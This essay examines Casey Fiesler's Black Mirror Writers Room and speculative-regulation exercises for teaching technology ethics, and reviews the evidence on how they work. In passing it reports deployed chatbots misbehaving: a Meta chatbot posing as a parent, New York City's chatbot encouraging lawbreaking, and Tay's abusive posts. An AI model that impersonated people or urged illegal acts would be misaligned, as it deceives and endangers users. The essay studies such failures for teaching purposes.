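# Casey Fiesler's Black Mirror Writers Room and the use of science fiction to teach technology ethics

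## Why Fiesler wants technologists to practise speculation

Casey Fiesler is an associate professor of information science at the University of Colorado Boulder, where she studies technology ethics, technology law and online communities. She joined the university in 2015, according to her curriculum vitae (2024). She has a doctorate in human-centered computing from Georgia Tech and a law degree from Vanderbilt, and she writes science fiction. In her best-known classroom exercise, the Black Mirror Writers Room, small groups of students imagine where a present-day technology might lead, pitch that future as an episode of a dystopian television series, and then say how people could avoid it.

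*Black Mirror* is a British anthology series that began in 2011. Most episodes show people harmed by technology slightly more advanced than today's. In "The Entire History of You", people have implants that record whatever they see and play it back in front of their eyes. In "Be Right Back", a young widow signs up for a chatbot that imitates her husband from the messages he left, and later upgrades to an android copy of him. This closeness to the present makes the show useful to teachers. Fiesler wrote in 2018, in How We Get To Next's *Black Mirror, Light Mirror*, that the best episodes take something we already have "just a step further".

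Design fiction is a related practice, used more by designers and researchers than in television. People invent an artefact, document or story that presents an imagined technology as real, such as a user manual for a device nobody has built, so that others can examine the technology's consequences. Klassen and Fiesler (2022), in *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination*, place the Writers Room in this tradition. They also cite earlier classroom uses of science fiction. Kohno and Johnson had students in a computer security class write science fiction prototypes in 2011, and Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei taught computer ethics through short stories. Writing for CASTAC (2019), a group of anthropologists who study science and technology, one teaching team described combining design fiction with ethical frameworks and scenario analysis, a planning method for tracing how social, economic and legal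 factors might steer a technology. They wanted students to stop thinking of technology as following a fixed course.

Fiesler wants students to learn what she calls "ethical speculation", which means deliberately imagining the possible harms and consequences of a technology before they happen. Her case for teaching it depends on a particular view of why technology harms people.

### Harm that nobody intended

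In an interview for CU Boulder's *Intervention! How Ethical Speculation Could Prevent Future Tech Trouble*, Fiesler said, "I think that many of the ethical problems in tech are unintentional." She thinks most designers care about ethics but fail to foresee the harm. One of her examples is Zoombombing, in which strangers broke into Zoom calls to shout abuse or show offensive material. Zoom's chief executive said afterwards, "The risks, the misuse, we never thought about that." She also cites Strava, whose founders probably never considered that a fitness tracker could reveal the locations of military bases.

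Fiesler's general explanation draws on the sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 paper *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. In slides for a 2022 talk, Fiesler takes two causes from Merton: incomplete analysis due to uncertainty, and error from assuming "functional equivalence" (roughly, expecting a new thing to work the way a familiar thing did). Klassen and Fiesler call uncertainty a root cause of harm even when everyone involved means well. They accept that some uncertainty is inevitable and propose intentional speculation as one way to reduce it.

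"Reducing" is probably too strong a word, because speculation mostly makes the analysis more complete and leaves much of the uncertainty in place. A designer who imagines a harasser joining a video call still doesn't know how likely that is, but now has another thing to check for. This is useful because a company cannot test for a misuse that nobody has identified.

In 2018 the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the computing profession, proposed that researchers write in their papers about the possible negative implications of their work. Fiesler saw scientists complain that this would force them to speculate, because they couldn't know what bad things might happen. In her How We Get To Next article, she called this a fair point and also the reason speculation belongs in the teaching of technology ethics.

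The complaint soon came back in another form. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began to require a statement of each paper's potential broader impact, covering both good and bad outcomes. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault then asked researchers about writing these statements, and some replied that they did not feel "qualified" to do it. Fiesler puts that answer on a slide, and it suits her argument better than the 2018 complaint does. If nobody can know the future, a course won't help. A researcher who feels unqualified might just need some practice. ("Some" is vague, though, and the quotation gives no idea of how common the feeling was.)

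### What lawyers and science fiction writers practise

Fiesler thinks people can get better at foresight. Her main evidence is that two groups she belongs to already train for something like it.

In a 2021 essay for the *Colorado Technology Law Journal*, *Innovating Like an Optimist, Preparing Like a Pessimist*, Fiesler recommends creative speculation to people who design, deploy and regulate technology. She argues that unanticipated consequences arise partly because foresight is difficult, but that people can cultivate it as a skill. She connects this skill to issue spotting, the part of learning to "think like a lawyer" in which students pick out every legal question in a complicated set of facts. Law teachers train them with "hypos", invented cases that test a rule in difficult situations. Fiesler combines this approach with science fiction, whose writers imagine how the world might be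 and what might go wrong in it, and describes how she uses the genre in her own teaching.

The essay's title describes Fiesler's own attitude. She discussed the essay on the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's podcast *Creative Speculation*, where she said that criticising technology is different from being against it, and that she cares about improving it because she loves it.

In the 2018 article, Fiesler illustrates the method with a class discussion of "The Entire History of You". One student asked whether crime would end if every memory were open to inspection, then wondered whether the police could look at memories at all, since the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. Another thought that using people's own memories against them would be self-incrimination, which the Fifth Amendment restricts. He added that people would surely develop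 social norms against playing back each other's memories whenever they liked. Fiesler reminded the students of an earlier discussion about whether the FBI should be able to make Apple unlock iPhones, and told them about *Katz v. United States*, the 1967 Supreme Court ruling that established reasonable expectations of privacy in phone calls.

We have to decide whether data from someone's Apple Watch or pacemaker can incriminate them, and a fictional memory implant raises much the same questions, such as who may open the record and whether it counts as testimony. The implant lets students consider these questions without their existing opinions about Apple or the FBI, and then apply them to real devices by analogy. Merton's second cause is relevant here because the analogy can also go wrong. A student who assumes that a pacemaker works like a phone call has made the functional equivalence mistake.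 Lawyers get a lot of practice at explaining why a new case differs from an old one, and a speculation exercise should presumably include some of that practice too.

Ed Finn, whose centre commissions science fiction from professional writers, gives one reason for using a story rather than a quicker checklist in *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. A writer has to decide who owns the invention, who pays for it, who maintains it and what happens when someone drops food into it. Finn calls this "speculative specificity", and thinks it pushes writers to work out second- and third-order consequences. Fiesler's own reason has more to do with timing, because law and ethical norms tend to react to events. Calls to regulate platforms like Facebook, for example, followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy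 exploited Facebook users' data. Fiction lets a class study a possible scandal before anyone is harmed, instead of waiting for a real one.

The comparison with law school is weak on feedback. A law teacher can point to the statute or precedent that a student missed, but a teacher usually can't correct a student's prediction about a new app, because the harm may appear years after the course ends or never. People can improve at a task without feedback, but it is harder, and they may become more fluent without becoming more accurate. Teachers could use past controversies to provide some of this feedback by describing a product as it stood at launch, asking students to predict what would happen, and then telling them what did. Fiesler's research project on ethical speculation begins by collecting and classifying past controversies.

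### Ethical debt and who pays it

When nobody does this thinking, what builds up is what Fiesler calls "ethical debt". She and Natalie Garrett, then a doctoral student, put forward the idea in *WIRED* in September 2020. They modelled it on the programming term "technical debt", which is the implied cost of future bug fixes when a team picks an easy solution now over a better one that would take longer. Fiesler defines ethical debt as the implied cost of not considering social and ethical harms now, on the assumption that you can fix them once you find out what they are.

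A team that ships messy code will usually have to clean it up, which gives it some reason to be careful. But with ethical debt, Fiesler wrote in 2023, "the people who incur it are rarely the people who pay". She cites the racial bias in widely used commercial facial analysis systems and in a medical risk prediction algorithm used on around 200 million Americans. The bias harmed patients and misidentified strangers, and it was found by outside researchers rather than the companies. Some of the harm can't be undone by the time anyone notices it, so "debt" may be too generous a word, since it suggests that the harm could be repaid.

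Fiesler applied the idea to generative AI in an April 2023 essay for The Conversation, *Artificial intelligence has social consequences, but who pays the price?*, which the World Economic Forum republished as *As AI develops rapidly, what is the future ethical cost?* She writes that she imagined the ledger starting to fill as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google and Microsoft followed with their own chatbots within months. Google's share price fell after its chatbot, Bard, confidently gave a wrong answer in its own demonstration. Microsoft had shut down its Twitter bot Tay almost immediately in 2016 after it produced misogynist and white supremacist posts, but the company still released a Bing chatbot, which unsettled some early users and repeated known misinformation.

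Fiesler argues that it is "disingenuous" to suggest technologists can't speculate accurately about many of the consequences of generative AI, though she acknowledges that companies could defend themselves by saying it is meant to produce things nobody foresaw. Her argument seems right if we separate particular outputs from kinds of outcome. Nobody could have predicted Tay's exact posts, but it was much easier to guess that people on Twitter would try to make a chatbot say vile things, and after 2016 Microsoft knew from experience that they would.

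One example in the same essay fits poorly with the view that most harm is unintentional. Fiesler quotes an internal email in which a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about "things that can be fixed later". The executive foresaw problems and chose to put them off. Fiesler's definition of ethical debt covers this case, since it includes the assumption that repairs can wait. But teaching people to notice a harm may change very little if a competitor is about to launch and other people will bear the harm. When the CU Boulder interviewer asked about incentives, Fiesler replied that she would like to think many companies want to do the right thing, and that the rest still have bad publicity to fear. She also hoped that companies with poor ethical reputations would lose good staff. Those pressures are real, but fairly weak compared with a race for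 a new market.

By the time Fiesler spoke to CU Boulder's *#Chatterbots* (2024), New York City's chatbot had encouraged small-business owners to break the law, Google's AI had recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza, and a Meta chatbot had posed as a parent to reassure another parent about local schools. She said Meta should have anticipated its chatbot's failure, because a large language model predicts the next word and does not look up facts. She was amazed that such rich companies kept being surprised. When she describes some of these uses to undergraduates in her ethics class, "they come up with all the things that could go wrong".

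This is encouraging but anecdotal evidence that foresight is achievable. We don't hear how many of the students' predictions never came true, or how much they had already read in the news. It also suggests that the companies may not have lacked imagination. If a room of undergraduates can spot the problem in one class, perhaps nobody at the company had the job of asking what could go wrong, or the people who did ask could not delay the launch. Fiesler could reasonably answer that undergraduates like these will staff future product teams, and that they need to learn the habit of asking before they get there.

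### Does speculation distract from harms happening now?

People have limited attention for ethics, so the time they spend on futures that may never arrive leaves less for someone an algorithm has already turned down for a job. This became a public dispute in spring 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter that called for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 and warned that AI might come to "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Critics replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored actual harms.

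Fiesler repeats that criticism in her World Economic Forum essay and seems to agree with it, though she also thinks AI development needs to slow down. Yet a few paragraphs earlier she asks how AI designers can learn to think more like science fiction writers, which seems to be asking them to consider hypothetical risks too.

Fiesler uses "speculation" to mean the ability to consider future consequences at all, including very near ones. She writes that she doesn't mean "designing with far-off robot wars in mind", and she notes that her students' speculation often starts from past patterns or the potential for bad actors. Harassers have turned up on many earlier platforms, for example, so past evidence supports predicting that they will turn up on the next one. On this reading, her objection to the letter would be that its scenarios rest on less evidence and draw attention away from people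 who are already losing out.

I suspect many of the letter's signatories would not be satisfied with that, and they would have a point.

It is hard to judge in advance how near a consequence is. In 2018 Fiesler asked whether anyone, a decade and a half earlier, could have imagined people using social media to try to influence elections. A rule of considering only near consequences would have excluded that possibility. Her argument doesn't show that the letter's worries were misplaced, and it doesn't really need to, because she is asking the narrower question of what a product might do to people after its release.

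Her fuller reply to the charge of distraction is that the futures in her classes are practice material. In the How We Get To Next article, she says that we shouldn't design regulation for technology that may or may not arrive, and that nobody has to legislate a robot's right to own property yet. Her other exercise, speculative regulation, is consistent with this because the laws, terms of service and social norms that a class writes for a technology shown in fiction aren't meant to be enacted. She argues that if you can think through the ethics of something that someone else might build in 50 years, you can do the same for what you might build "next week".

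That answers the worry about priorities, since a student who drafts a custody law for androids isn't asking a legislature to pass one. The exercise still takes class time, and whether it is worth that time depends on whether speculating about technology 50 years away helps students anticipate problems with a product due next week. Fiesler presents this as close to obvious, but it is an empirical claim about whether a skill transfers, and there are reasons to doubt it. Technologists reviewing next week's product are examining their own work for a manager who wants it finished, and they would rather not find anything wrong. The android exercise involves none of these pressures. If students learn to write a good dystopia but get no better at examining their own work, the objection about wasted attention still applies. The Writers Room is less open to this doubt than the android cases, because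 its groups begin with a current problem such as algorithmic bias or online harassment and speculate only a little beyond it.

Speculation is a fairly small part of Fiesler's recent teaching. The outline of her online AI ethics course at CU Boulder, *CSCA 5274*, lists five teaching modules, four of which cover work, education, creativity and social AI. The fifth, which takes under six of roughly 32 hours, pairs speculation about unintended consequences with practical tools for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, and stresses that human choices and institutional incentives shape the future. Her talk *AI Ethics for Everyone with Casey Fiesler* (2026), for NCWIT, a US organisation that promotes women's participation in computing, also deals mainly with the present. She argues there that AI literacy should mean knowing how these systems work and what their impacts are, and that many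 non-specialists can learn enough to criticise them.

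## How to run the two exercises

Fiesler described both exercises in her 2018 How We Get To Next article and invited other teachers to use them however they liked. In speculative regulation, the class works out rules for a future that a scriptwriter has already imagined. In the Writers Room, students also have to imagine the future themselves. A teacher with time for both should probably start with speculative regulation, so that students have studied a finished episode before they pitch their own.

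### Speculative regulation

The class begins by watching a story about a technology that many people in its world could use. Fiesler shows "Be Right Back", in which a widow buys a chatbot of her dead husband and then an android. Fiesler then asks the class what regulation that world would have. Which current laws might cover "bringing back" a dead person as a robot, and what new laws would people write? What would the company put in its terms of service? What social norms would form, and what ethical decisions would individuals face?

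Keeping these questions apart helps because each makes different people responsible. If students dislike the idea of someone ordering a copy of an ex, they could propose making it a crime, having the company refuse the order, or relying on friends to find it creepy.

Fiesler thinks this discussion can be interesting on its own, but she follows it with hard cases modelled on law school "hypos". In case 9 on her slides, a divorced man wants a robot of his dead child, and the child's mother strongly objects.

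Suppose the class answered the open question by saying the next of kin should decide. That rule seems fine for the widow, but Case 9 has two next of kin with equally good claims, so the rule doesn't settle who decides. The class could require both parents to agree, which in practice gives the mother a veto. Or it could require the dead person's consent in advance, but a small child can't give that. Students now have to say whether they wanted to protect the wishes of the dead or the feelings of the bereaved. The open question allowed them to state a principle without saying what happens when it conflicts with another.

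A teacher can extend the case by changing one fact at a time. For example, the child might have been 17 and had asked for a robot, or the father might want only a chatbot. If students change their answer, that fact matters to them, and they can write it into the rule.

In Fiesler's other cases, students consider whether a robot can have custody of a child, ask for a divorce or hold a copyright, whether anyone faces consequences for mistreating it, who is responsible for its care, and who is liable for what it does. Comparing their answers also shows whether the class is being consistent. Students who let the robot seek custody are treating it as a person, and they may notice an inconsistency if they have already made its owner liable for it as if it were a dog.

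Fiesler recorded the students' changing policy choices on a whiteboard. The first time she tried the exercise, they had some fairly complex regulations by the end of the class period, including several provisions for the robotics company's terms of service. She found the exercise a good way to think through conflicts between stakeholders, kinds of liability and who holds power. Leaving the old rules on the board is useful because a rule that students rewrite to settle Case 9 may work badly for Case 2.

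Fiesler thinks the exercise works best when the technology seems feasible, or at least lies on a "foreseeable straight line" from what we can do now. If the technology is close, students can look up the laws that already apply and think of changes that a company could make this year. A more distant technology, such as the memory implant, lets them set aside their opinions of particular companies and raises questions that no current product does, such as whether a robot has rights. But an argument about robot personhood can easily fill the hour. "Be Right Back" includes a chatbot, which Fiesler said in 2018 wasn't far off and which language models have since made easy to build, and an android, which is still a long way off. A teacher who wants practical rules could limit the discussion to the chatbot.

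Instructors can also use other fiction. Fiesler has used the films *Minority Report* and *The Circle* (she prefers the book) and Cory Doctorow's short stories "Scroogled" and "Car Wars". Short stories are convenient because students can read them before class.

### The Writers Room

Fiesler shares a slide deck for this exercise. Putting her article together with Klassen and Fiesler's description of the deck gives the following order:

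1. Compare a few *Black Mirror* episodes with recent news.
2. Put students into small groups, each with a current issue such as algorithmic bias, online harassment or misinformation.
3. Ask where the technology might go next, taking it just one step further.
4. Identify the harm that could result.
5. Choose the person whose story would best show that harm.
6. Write a short pitch on a slide that looks like an episode's page on Netflix.
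7. Share the pitches.
8. Finish with Light Mirror, asking how to avoid this future or reach a better one.

The comparison with news is partly for students who don't know the show, but it also gives the class a model of the reasoning they are about to do. In "Nosedive", for example, people live by a system of social ratings with extreme consequences. Klassen and Fiesler suggest asking why a society would agree to this, which leads students back to their own use of social media.

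"One step further" is the hardest instruction to follow. One of Fiesler's groups, thinking about privacy, imagined a "post-choice" world in which technology knows everything about us and sends us what we need. Fiesler suggested a plot about someone who grows more and more upset by the intrusion, until an Amazon package arrives containing a book called *So You're Having an Existential Crisis About Privacy*. The only change to online shopping is that nobody has to place the order. Another class started from Cambridge Analytica and ended up with a "benevolent" AI that manipulates the emotions of everyone on Earth to keep the peace, until it realises that the planet is overpopulated. That sounds like a good episode, but it is several steps beyond Cambridge Analytica. It would be hard to work out from it what a designer at a social media company should do differently, so a teacher might ask the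 group to pitch the first year of the scheme instead.

Some students will need more help than a blank slide gives them. Krutka, Heath and Staudt Willet had earlier written a set of ethical questions for students to ask about a technology. With a fourth colleague, they found that the questions alone didn't always produce deep thinking, and turned to dystopian stories in *Black Mirror Pedagogy*. The paper's warm-up is a version of the word game Mad Libs. Without seeing the story, students supply a company, its slogan, a powerful group and three functions of a technology, and the teacher reads out the absurd result. Students then write their own dystopia from a template with gaps for who uses the technology to harm whom, how the company profits and which existing inequality gets worse. The template makes the business model hard to forget, but its wording makes the harm deliberate. This rules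 out harm from well-meant products that go wrong, the kind of harm Fiesler most wants students to foresee.

### How long it takes

In *Black Mirror Writer's Room*, Brittany Johnson-Matthews gives timings for a version used in a George Mason University course on equity and ethics in software engineering. Students brainstorm alone for about 10 minutes, writing down news items, worries and where they think an issue is heading. They then form groups and spend about 30 minutes choosing one idea and finding headlines to support it. After a break, they spend about 30 minutes working out the protagonist's story and another 30 making the pitch, which needs a title, an image and a plot summary of 50 to 100 words that may give away the ending.

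That comes to 100 minutes without the break, and the groups present a week later. This schedule is one instructor's adaptation and suits a long seminar. In a 50-minute class, the simplest way to save time is to assign the topics and hand out the news stories beforehand, which removes most of the first 40 minutes. Cutting Light Mirror would also save time, but students would then do only the half of the exercise about things going wrong.

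The word limit is useful because a pitch of under 100 words has room for only one decision and its result, so a group has to know which decision its story is about. In one of Johnson-Matthews's sample pitches, "Driven by Morality", a man can buy a cheaper self-driving car that always protects other people or a more expensive one that guarantees his own safety. He buys the expensive one, and it kills a pedestrian on his way to work.

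### Choices for the teacher

Fiesler assigns each group an issue that the class has already covered, so the groups cover different parts of the course and everyone has done some reading on their topic. In the shared deck, groups choose their own topics by default. Johnson-Matthews provides a list of 18 example topics, from predictive policing to online dating, and students also bring their own ideas to the group. Free choice is better for finding out what students worry about, and they may work harder on a topic they chose, but several groups may pick whatever was in the news that week. Assigned topics seem safer for a first attempt or a short class.

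A second choice is whether to show an episode. Fiesler typically uses at least one in class, though an episode can take up most of an ordinary class period. Johnson-Matthews plays a trailer and pairs episodes with headlines, including one about a military project to record whole human lives. In *Lecture Activity*, a plan from another computing course, students watch either "Nosedive" or "Joan Is Awful" as homework, then spend 5 minutes of class on general reflection and 10 minutes on questions specific to their group. For speculative regulation, everyone needs to know the details of the fictional world, so students should watch the whole episode, in class or at home. For the Writers Room, a trailer and some examples are usually enough, and showing less may even help, because students who have just watched an episode could copy it.

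The exercise also changes with the course. Fiesler says she doesn't intend it only for ethics classes, and one instructor whom Klassen and Fiesler interviewed ran it in a machine learning course after a lecture on ethical issues in the field. Students in a technical class know less about law and policy than those who have spent weeks reading about them in a general ethics class, but they can say in detail what they would change in the system, and they consider the ethical question alongside the method that raises it. *Critiquing Computing Artifacts through Programming Satirical Python Scripts* (2023) offers another option for programming courses, in which the satire takes the form of code.

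### A worked example

The example below starts from an idea in Fiesler's article. Parts labeled "Fiesler" come from her, and parts labeled "added" go beyond her article for illustration.

1. **News (added).** The group reads about the Cambridge Analytica scandal.
2. **Issue (added).** It takes social media privacy, one of the topics Fiesler assigns.
3. **One step further (Fiesler).** Machine learning works out from your social media traces that you are sick and sends you medication. Perhaps Alexa can tell from your voice. Fiesler didn't find this very creepy, so she made the system purely profit-motivated. It now calculates, from how depressed you seem, whether it is more likely to make a sale by advertising antidepressants or heroin.
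4. **Harm (Fiesler's idea, with added numbers).** Suppose the system estimates a 2% chance that a certain user will buy antidepressants and a 5% chance that she will buy heroin. It advertises heroin. Nothing in the calculation represents what happens to her afterwards, so the harm doesn't require a malicious programmer or a bug.
5. **Protagonist (added).** The group considers an average user with no history of drug use. But the system would probably show that person antidepressants, and there would be no story. Someone recovering from addiction is much more likely to buy heroin, so the system would pick out the people whom the advertisement could hurt most. The group chooses a nurse called Nadia.
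6. **Pitch (added).** The title is "Next Best Offer". "Nadia, a nurse, has been off heroin for eight months when her marriage ends. She stops replying to friends, and the advertising system on her phone classes her as depressed. For a week it shows her antidepressants. She ignores them, so it switches to the product she is now likelier to buy. Her brother Tom, who wrote the ranking software, is celebrating the company's best quarter when the hospital rings."
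7. **Sharing (added).** A classmate points out that selling heroin is already illegal. The group replaces it with online gambling. The plot still works, and now the law may have no ready answer.
8. **Light Mirror (added).** The group asks what Tom could have done.

The third step is the one to imitate because it makes the system creepier by changing the goal that the company gives it, while the system's ability to detect illness hardly changes. Students often look for a more powerful gadget when they could ask who makes money from the one they have.

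Tom could refuse to build a depression score. That might not be enough, because a model trained to predict sales can learn from late-night scrolling and unanswered messages even if no one labels them as signs of depression. He could set up test accounts that behave like depressed users and compare the advertisements they see with those shown to other accounts. He could also propose a list of products that the company will never use health data to advertise. He would also need someone with the authority to delay the launch if the test went badly.

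### Why Fiesler asks about the technologist

Fiesler's discussions of how to avoid the bad future usually turn to stakeholders, responsibilities and regulation. She pushes students to also ask what the people creating the algorithm could do, because "it's too easy to just say, 'We should have laws for that.'" Recommending a law is easy partly because it leaves the work to somebody else. A student can recommend a law against exploitative advertising without saying what counts as exploitative, but has to decide that to write Tom's test. Many computing students will also have a say in a product long before they have a say in legislation.

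Groups should still consider the law. In *The Black Mirror Writers' Room*, a session description on Mozilla's forum, Fiesler asks participants for steps they could take now in regulation, technology design and social change. The three depend on one another. Tom's company would lose revenue by dropping the gambling advertisements, and if its competitors kept theirs, he might lose the argument with his manager. A law that bound all of them would make that argument easier to win. A teacher could ask each group for one step a technologist can take alone and one that needs a rule for everybody.

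Besides having students work on preventing harm, Fiesler encourages them to plot a future in which technology makes society better, and to say how we could get there. In a happier version of the story, Nadia might switch on the mood detection herself when she leaves rehab and choose a friend for it to contact. This version raises its own questions, such as whether she can turn the system off on the night she most needs it.

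Fiesler admits that these plots "tend to be less compelling", and suspects that this is why stories about evil technology are so common. They are less compelling partly because nothing happens when prevention works. She keeps them because they are a more uplifting way to end. The *Black Mirror* episode "San Junipero" has a positive ending. According to Popverse's *Black Mirror's Charlie Brooker recalls challenging himself to dive into new territory*, the show's creator wanted one because too many bleak endings would make the series predictable. Students could make their own versions less dull by giving the hero an obstacle, such as Tom having to persuade his manager to give up a profitable quarter.

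They may also need more time. In the workshops described in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), participants wrote an optimistic story, set two years ahead, about generative AI reducing harm in their own field. They had about 15 minutes to write alone and about 45 to read the stories aloud and discuss them. Light Mirror often gets only the time left at the end of a class. Johnson-Matthews avoids this by making Light Mirror part of the following week's presentation, along with real headlines that match the story. This gives students time to think, but it also leaves them with only the dystopia for a week.

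### A version for industry teams

Designers have a similar exercise called Black Mirror Brainstorming. *Surveying a Landscape of Ethics-Focused Design Methods* (Chivukula, Li and colleagues, 2021) includes it among 63 methods and cites a 2018 article by Joshua Mauldin as the source. Web Directions' *Black Mirror Brainstorms* instead credits the idea to Aaron Z. Lewis and compares the exercise to penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses.

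Everyday Ethics' *Black Mirror Brainstorming* summarises Mauldin's steps for a team of three or four designers. They start with a hypothetical, list its possible negative effects and invent a line that someone in an episode might say about the situation. They then describe whom the idea was for, its good intention, how it went wrong and how that affected the people around it. They make a poster for each episode, compare the posters, look for patterns and consider how these relate to their current and upcoming work. Stephens's *Black Mirror Exercise* offers a template for a similar 45- to 60-minute session that ends with "anti-goals", outcomes that the team wants its product to avoid.

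The main difference from the Writers Room is that the team imagines harm from its own work, whereas students can usually blame somebody else's company. This makes the result easier to use, because the team can add an anti-goal directly to its product plan. It probably also makes honesty harder, because a designer who pitches a convincing disaster may be criticising a colleague's feature. Students can practise without that worry, and a teacher could prepare them for it by repeating the exercise with the students' own course projects.

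## What instructors report and what has been measured

Most of the evidence on how the Writers Room goes in other people's classrooms comes from Klassen and Fiesler's interviews with 12 university instructors in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The researchers advertised the study on social media and contacted people who had posted publicly about the exercise or had noted their use of it in an open document linked from Fiesler's slide deck.

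Two of the 12 had devised similar exercises independently. Victoria Dean, who taught robotics ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, had students write a short screenplay, and a lecturer at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute asked students for a sketch that conveyed their anxieties or hopes about a current technology. Klassen did the interviews. She and Fiesler then coded the transcripts separately and compared notes until they had a set of themes.

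### What the students imagined

Many of the classes took place in 2020 or 2021, so COVID-19 came up a lot. One group imagined contact tracing that punished people for breaking quarantine. Other common topics were work, surveillance and medicine. Students often wrote about well-meant technology that fails. In one episode, a medical app that has replaced human diagnosis doesn't recognise the pandemic.

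Robin Brewer, who taught an accessibility course at the University of Michigan, described an episode inspired by class readings on AI and hiring. In it, an autistic applicant who doesn't make eye contact can't impress an AI interviewer, and the system in effect bars the applicant from any future job. A human interviewer could make the same mistake, but the applicant could then try another company. If every employer buys the same software, they will all make the same mistake. A designer who tested the system at only one company could easily miss this.

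In another episode from Brewer's class, an AI makes life-and-death decisions in an emergency room while a doctor tries to uncover bias in the algorithm. The doctor makes a good protagonist, but a designer would need to know more about the bias to do anything about it. A teacher could ask the group which patients the system gets wrong, and why. Perhaps it judges how sick patients are by how much care they received in the past, so patients who couldn't afford a doctor look healthy.

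These are episodes that instructors remembered and chose to mention, so they are probably better than average.

### What instructors liked

The instructors overwhelmingly described the exercise as fun and creative. Neil Ernst, of the University of Victoria in Canada, said that engineering students found their required ethics class "pretty dry" and that the exercise covered the same issues in a different way. Andrea Grover, of the University of Nebraska at Omaha, thought technology students didn't often get to use their imaginations. Several instructors also valued that students could work together, especially during the pandemic. The exercise worked well in Zoom breakout rooms, and Brewer found it a little easier online because shared slides showed each group's progress.

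Several instructors ran the exercise in the middle or at the end of a course so that students could draw on what they had learned. Annuska Zolyomi, who used it in a University of Washington class on input and interaction, said it showed the "synthesis of the knowledge" that students had built up over the quarter. The episode about the autistic applicant, for example, combines the class's readings on hiring with its material on disability. Teachers can also check whether a group has understood how a hiring algorithm works, even though they can't mark its prediction about 2040.

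The instructor who used the exercise in a machine learning class had another reason. He was comfortable explaining k-nearest neighbours, a method that classifies a new case by looking at the most similar old ones, but felt that lecturing about ethics wasn't his role. The exercise let his students think about ethics without a lecture. This may be its most useful feature for a computing department, since it lets more instructors cover ethics. But an instructor who doesn't feel able to lecture on a subject may struggle to notice when a group's argument is weak.

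### What goes wrong, and what might help

Some instructors without much training in ethics found the discussions intimidating. In class, they might praise each pitch and move on. Zolyomi suggested a separate primer on the ethical, social and political implications of technology for instructors to read beforehand. Others wanted suggestions for modifying the exercise and examples of how colleagues had run it.

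Students who don't know the series can have trouble too. A lecturer at a British design school said the exercise had worked well because the whole class had watched *Black Mirror*. Ernst pointed out that students who speak English as a second language may not have come across much science fiction in English, and worried about giving Western examples to students from other cultures. Some instructors showed an episode or a few scenes first. When there wasn't time, students had to rely on the introductory slides.

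One instructor already thought the show had been more culturally relevant five years earlier, so this problem may get worse. Teachers could spend longer introducing the show, or they could drop it, since students can take a technology one step further without reference to a particular programme. In *Generative AI and Ethical Speculation*, a call for survey participants, Fiesler's research group, the Internet Rules Lab, asks adults to pitch a story about generative AI going wrong and tells them they don't have to know anything about *Black Mirror*.

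A harder problem is that a scenario one student finds dystopian may be part of another student's life. Ernst gave the example of asking a class to imagine secret police using facial recognition when some students come from places where this already happens. Another instructor had students from mainland China whose episodes featured social credit and smart masks. Klassen and Fiesler advise instructors to know their students and adapt the exercise to them. A teacher who doesn't know the class well could offer a choice of topics, so that nobody has to turn a painful experience into a pitch or explain it to the group.

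Finally, the machine learning instructor wished he had done more debriefing, particularly because many of the scenarios seemed close to current technology. Grover wanted more discussion of how to protect people and create good outcomes, which is the purpose of Light Mirror. She also suggested telling students what their episodes reflected about their "collective fears".

That suggestion is useful because the harms students fear most may not be the most likely ones. Dan McQuillan, of Goldsmiths, University of London, noticed that his students wrote a lot about technology's effect on work, and thought this expressed anxiety about their own prospects. If most groups in a class pitch episodes about losing jobs, the teacher could ask whether they chose that harm because they think it is the most likely or because they are about to graduate and worry about finding work.

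### How far to trust the interviews

The way the researchers recruited these instructors favoured people who liked the exercise. A teacher who tried it once, found it didn't work and never mentioned it again would have been hard to find. Fiesler also designed the exercise, and instructors may have been reluctant to criticise it in a study she co-wrote, although Klassen did the interviewing, which probably helped. The researchers didn't interview or test any students, and they had no comparison group.

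I would still trust the list of problems, because these instructors had little reason to exaggerate them. The interviews are also decent evidence that the exercise is practical in quite different courses. They are weaker evidence that students enjoyed it, since we only have their teachers' impressions. The interviews can't show whether students got better at anticipating harm. Klassen and Fiesler write that "it may be a stretch" to expect a single session to affect students permanently or deeply, and hope that repeated exercises across a degree would do more.

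A later paper, *Critiquing Computing Artifacts through Programming Satirical Python Scripts*, cites the interviews but makes the result sound a little stronger, describing the Writers Room as "extremely well received by the students and instructors". Its own study did survey students. In one-hour sessions, an instructor asked 51 high school and community college students to write satirical programs about times when software had failed to account for their identities, and 80% enjoyed doing so. This is better evidence of enjoyment, but it is for a different exercise and doesn't show what the students learned.

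### Evidence from students' own work

York and Conley (2020), in *Creative anticipatory ethical reasoning with scenario analysis and design fiction*, studied a method closer to Fiesler's. It combined scenario analysis, design fiction and ethical frameworks. They used it in five sections of an introductory course on the social contexts of science and technology, required for science and engineering majors. They tried two variations and report that in both, students changed their ideas of what responsible innovation involves. Students moved from seeing technologies as unproblematic solutions towards seeing them as part of social life, where they might diverge from their designers' intentions.

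This is close to what Fiesler wants students to learn, and it comes from the students themselves. But both variations used the method, so comparing them can't show what students would have learned from an ordinary version of the course. The exercise was also more elaborate than a short pitch. In *Responsible Innovation and Ethical Reasoning with Design Fiction*, York and Conley describe students building models with clay, paint and 3D printers, including an underwater city. Before analysing the students' reflections, they wrote that the project "felt like a huge success". They also advised teachers to consider how much guidance and reflection time students would need.

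Students may also learn from each other's pitches. *An Integrative Review of Engineering Ethics Education at Delft University of Technology* describes an exercise in which groups of three improvised a scene with an engineer, a talking device and the person who benefits from it. Students improved more at recognising ethical issues by watching their peers than by performing. If the same is true of the Writers Room, a teacher who is running late should cut the time for polishing slides before cutting the time for sharing them.

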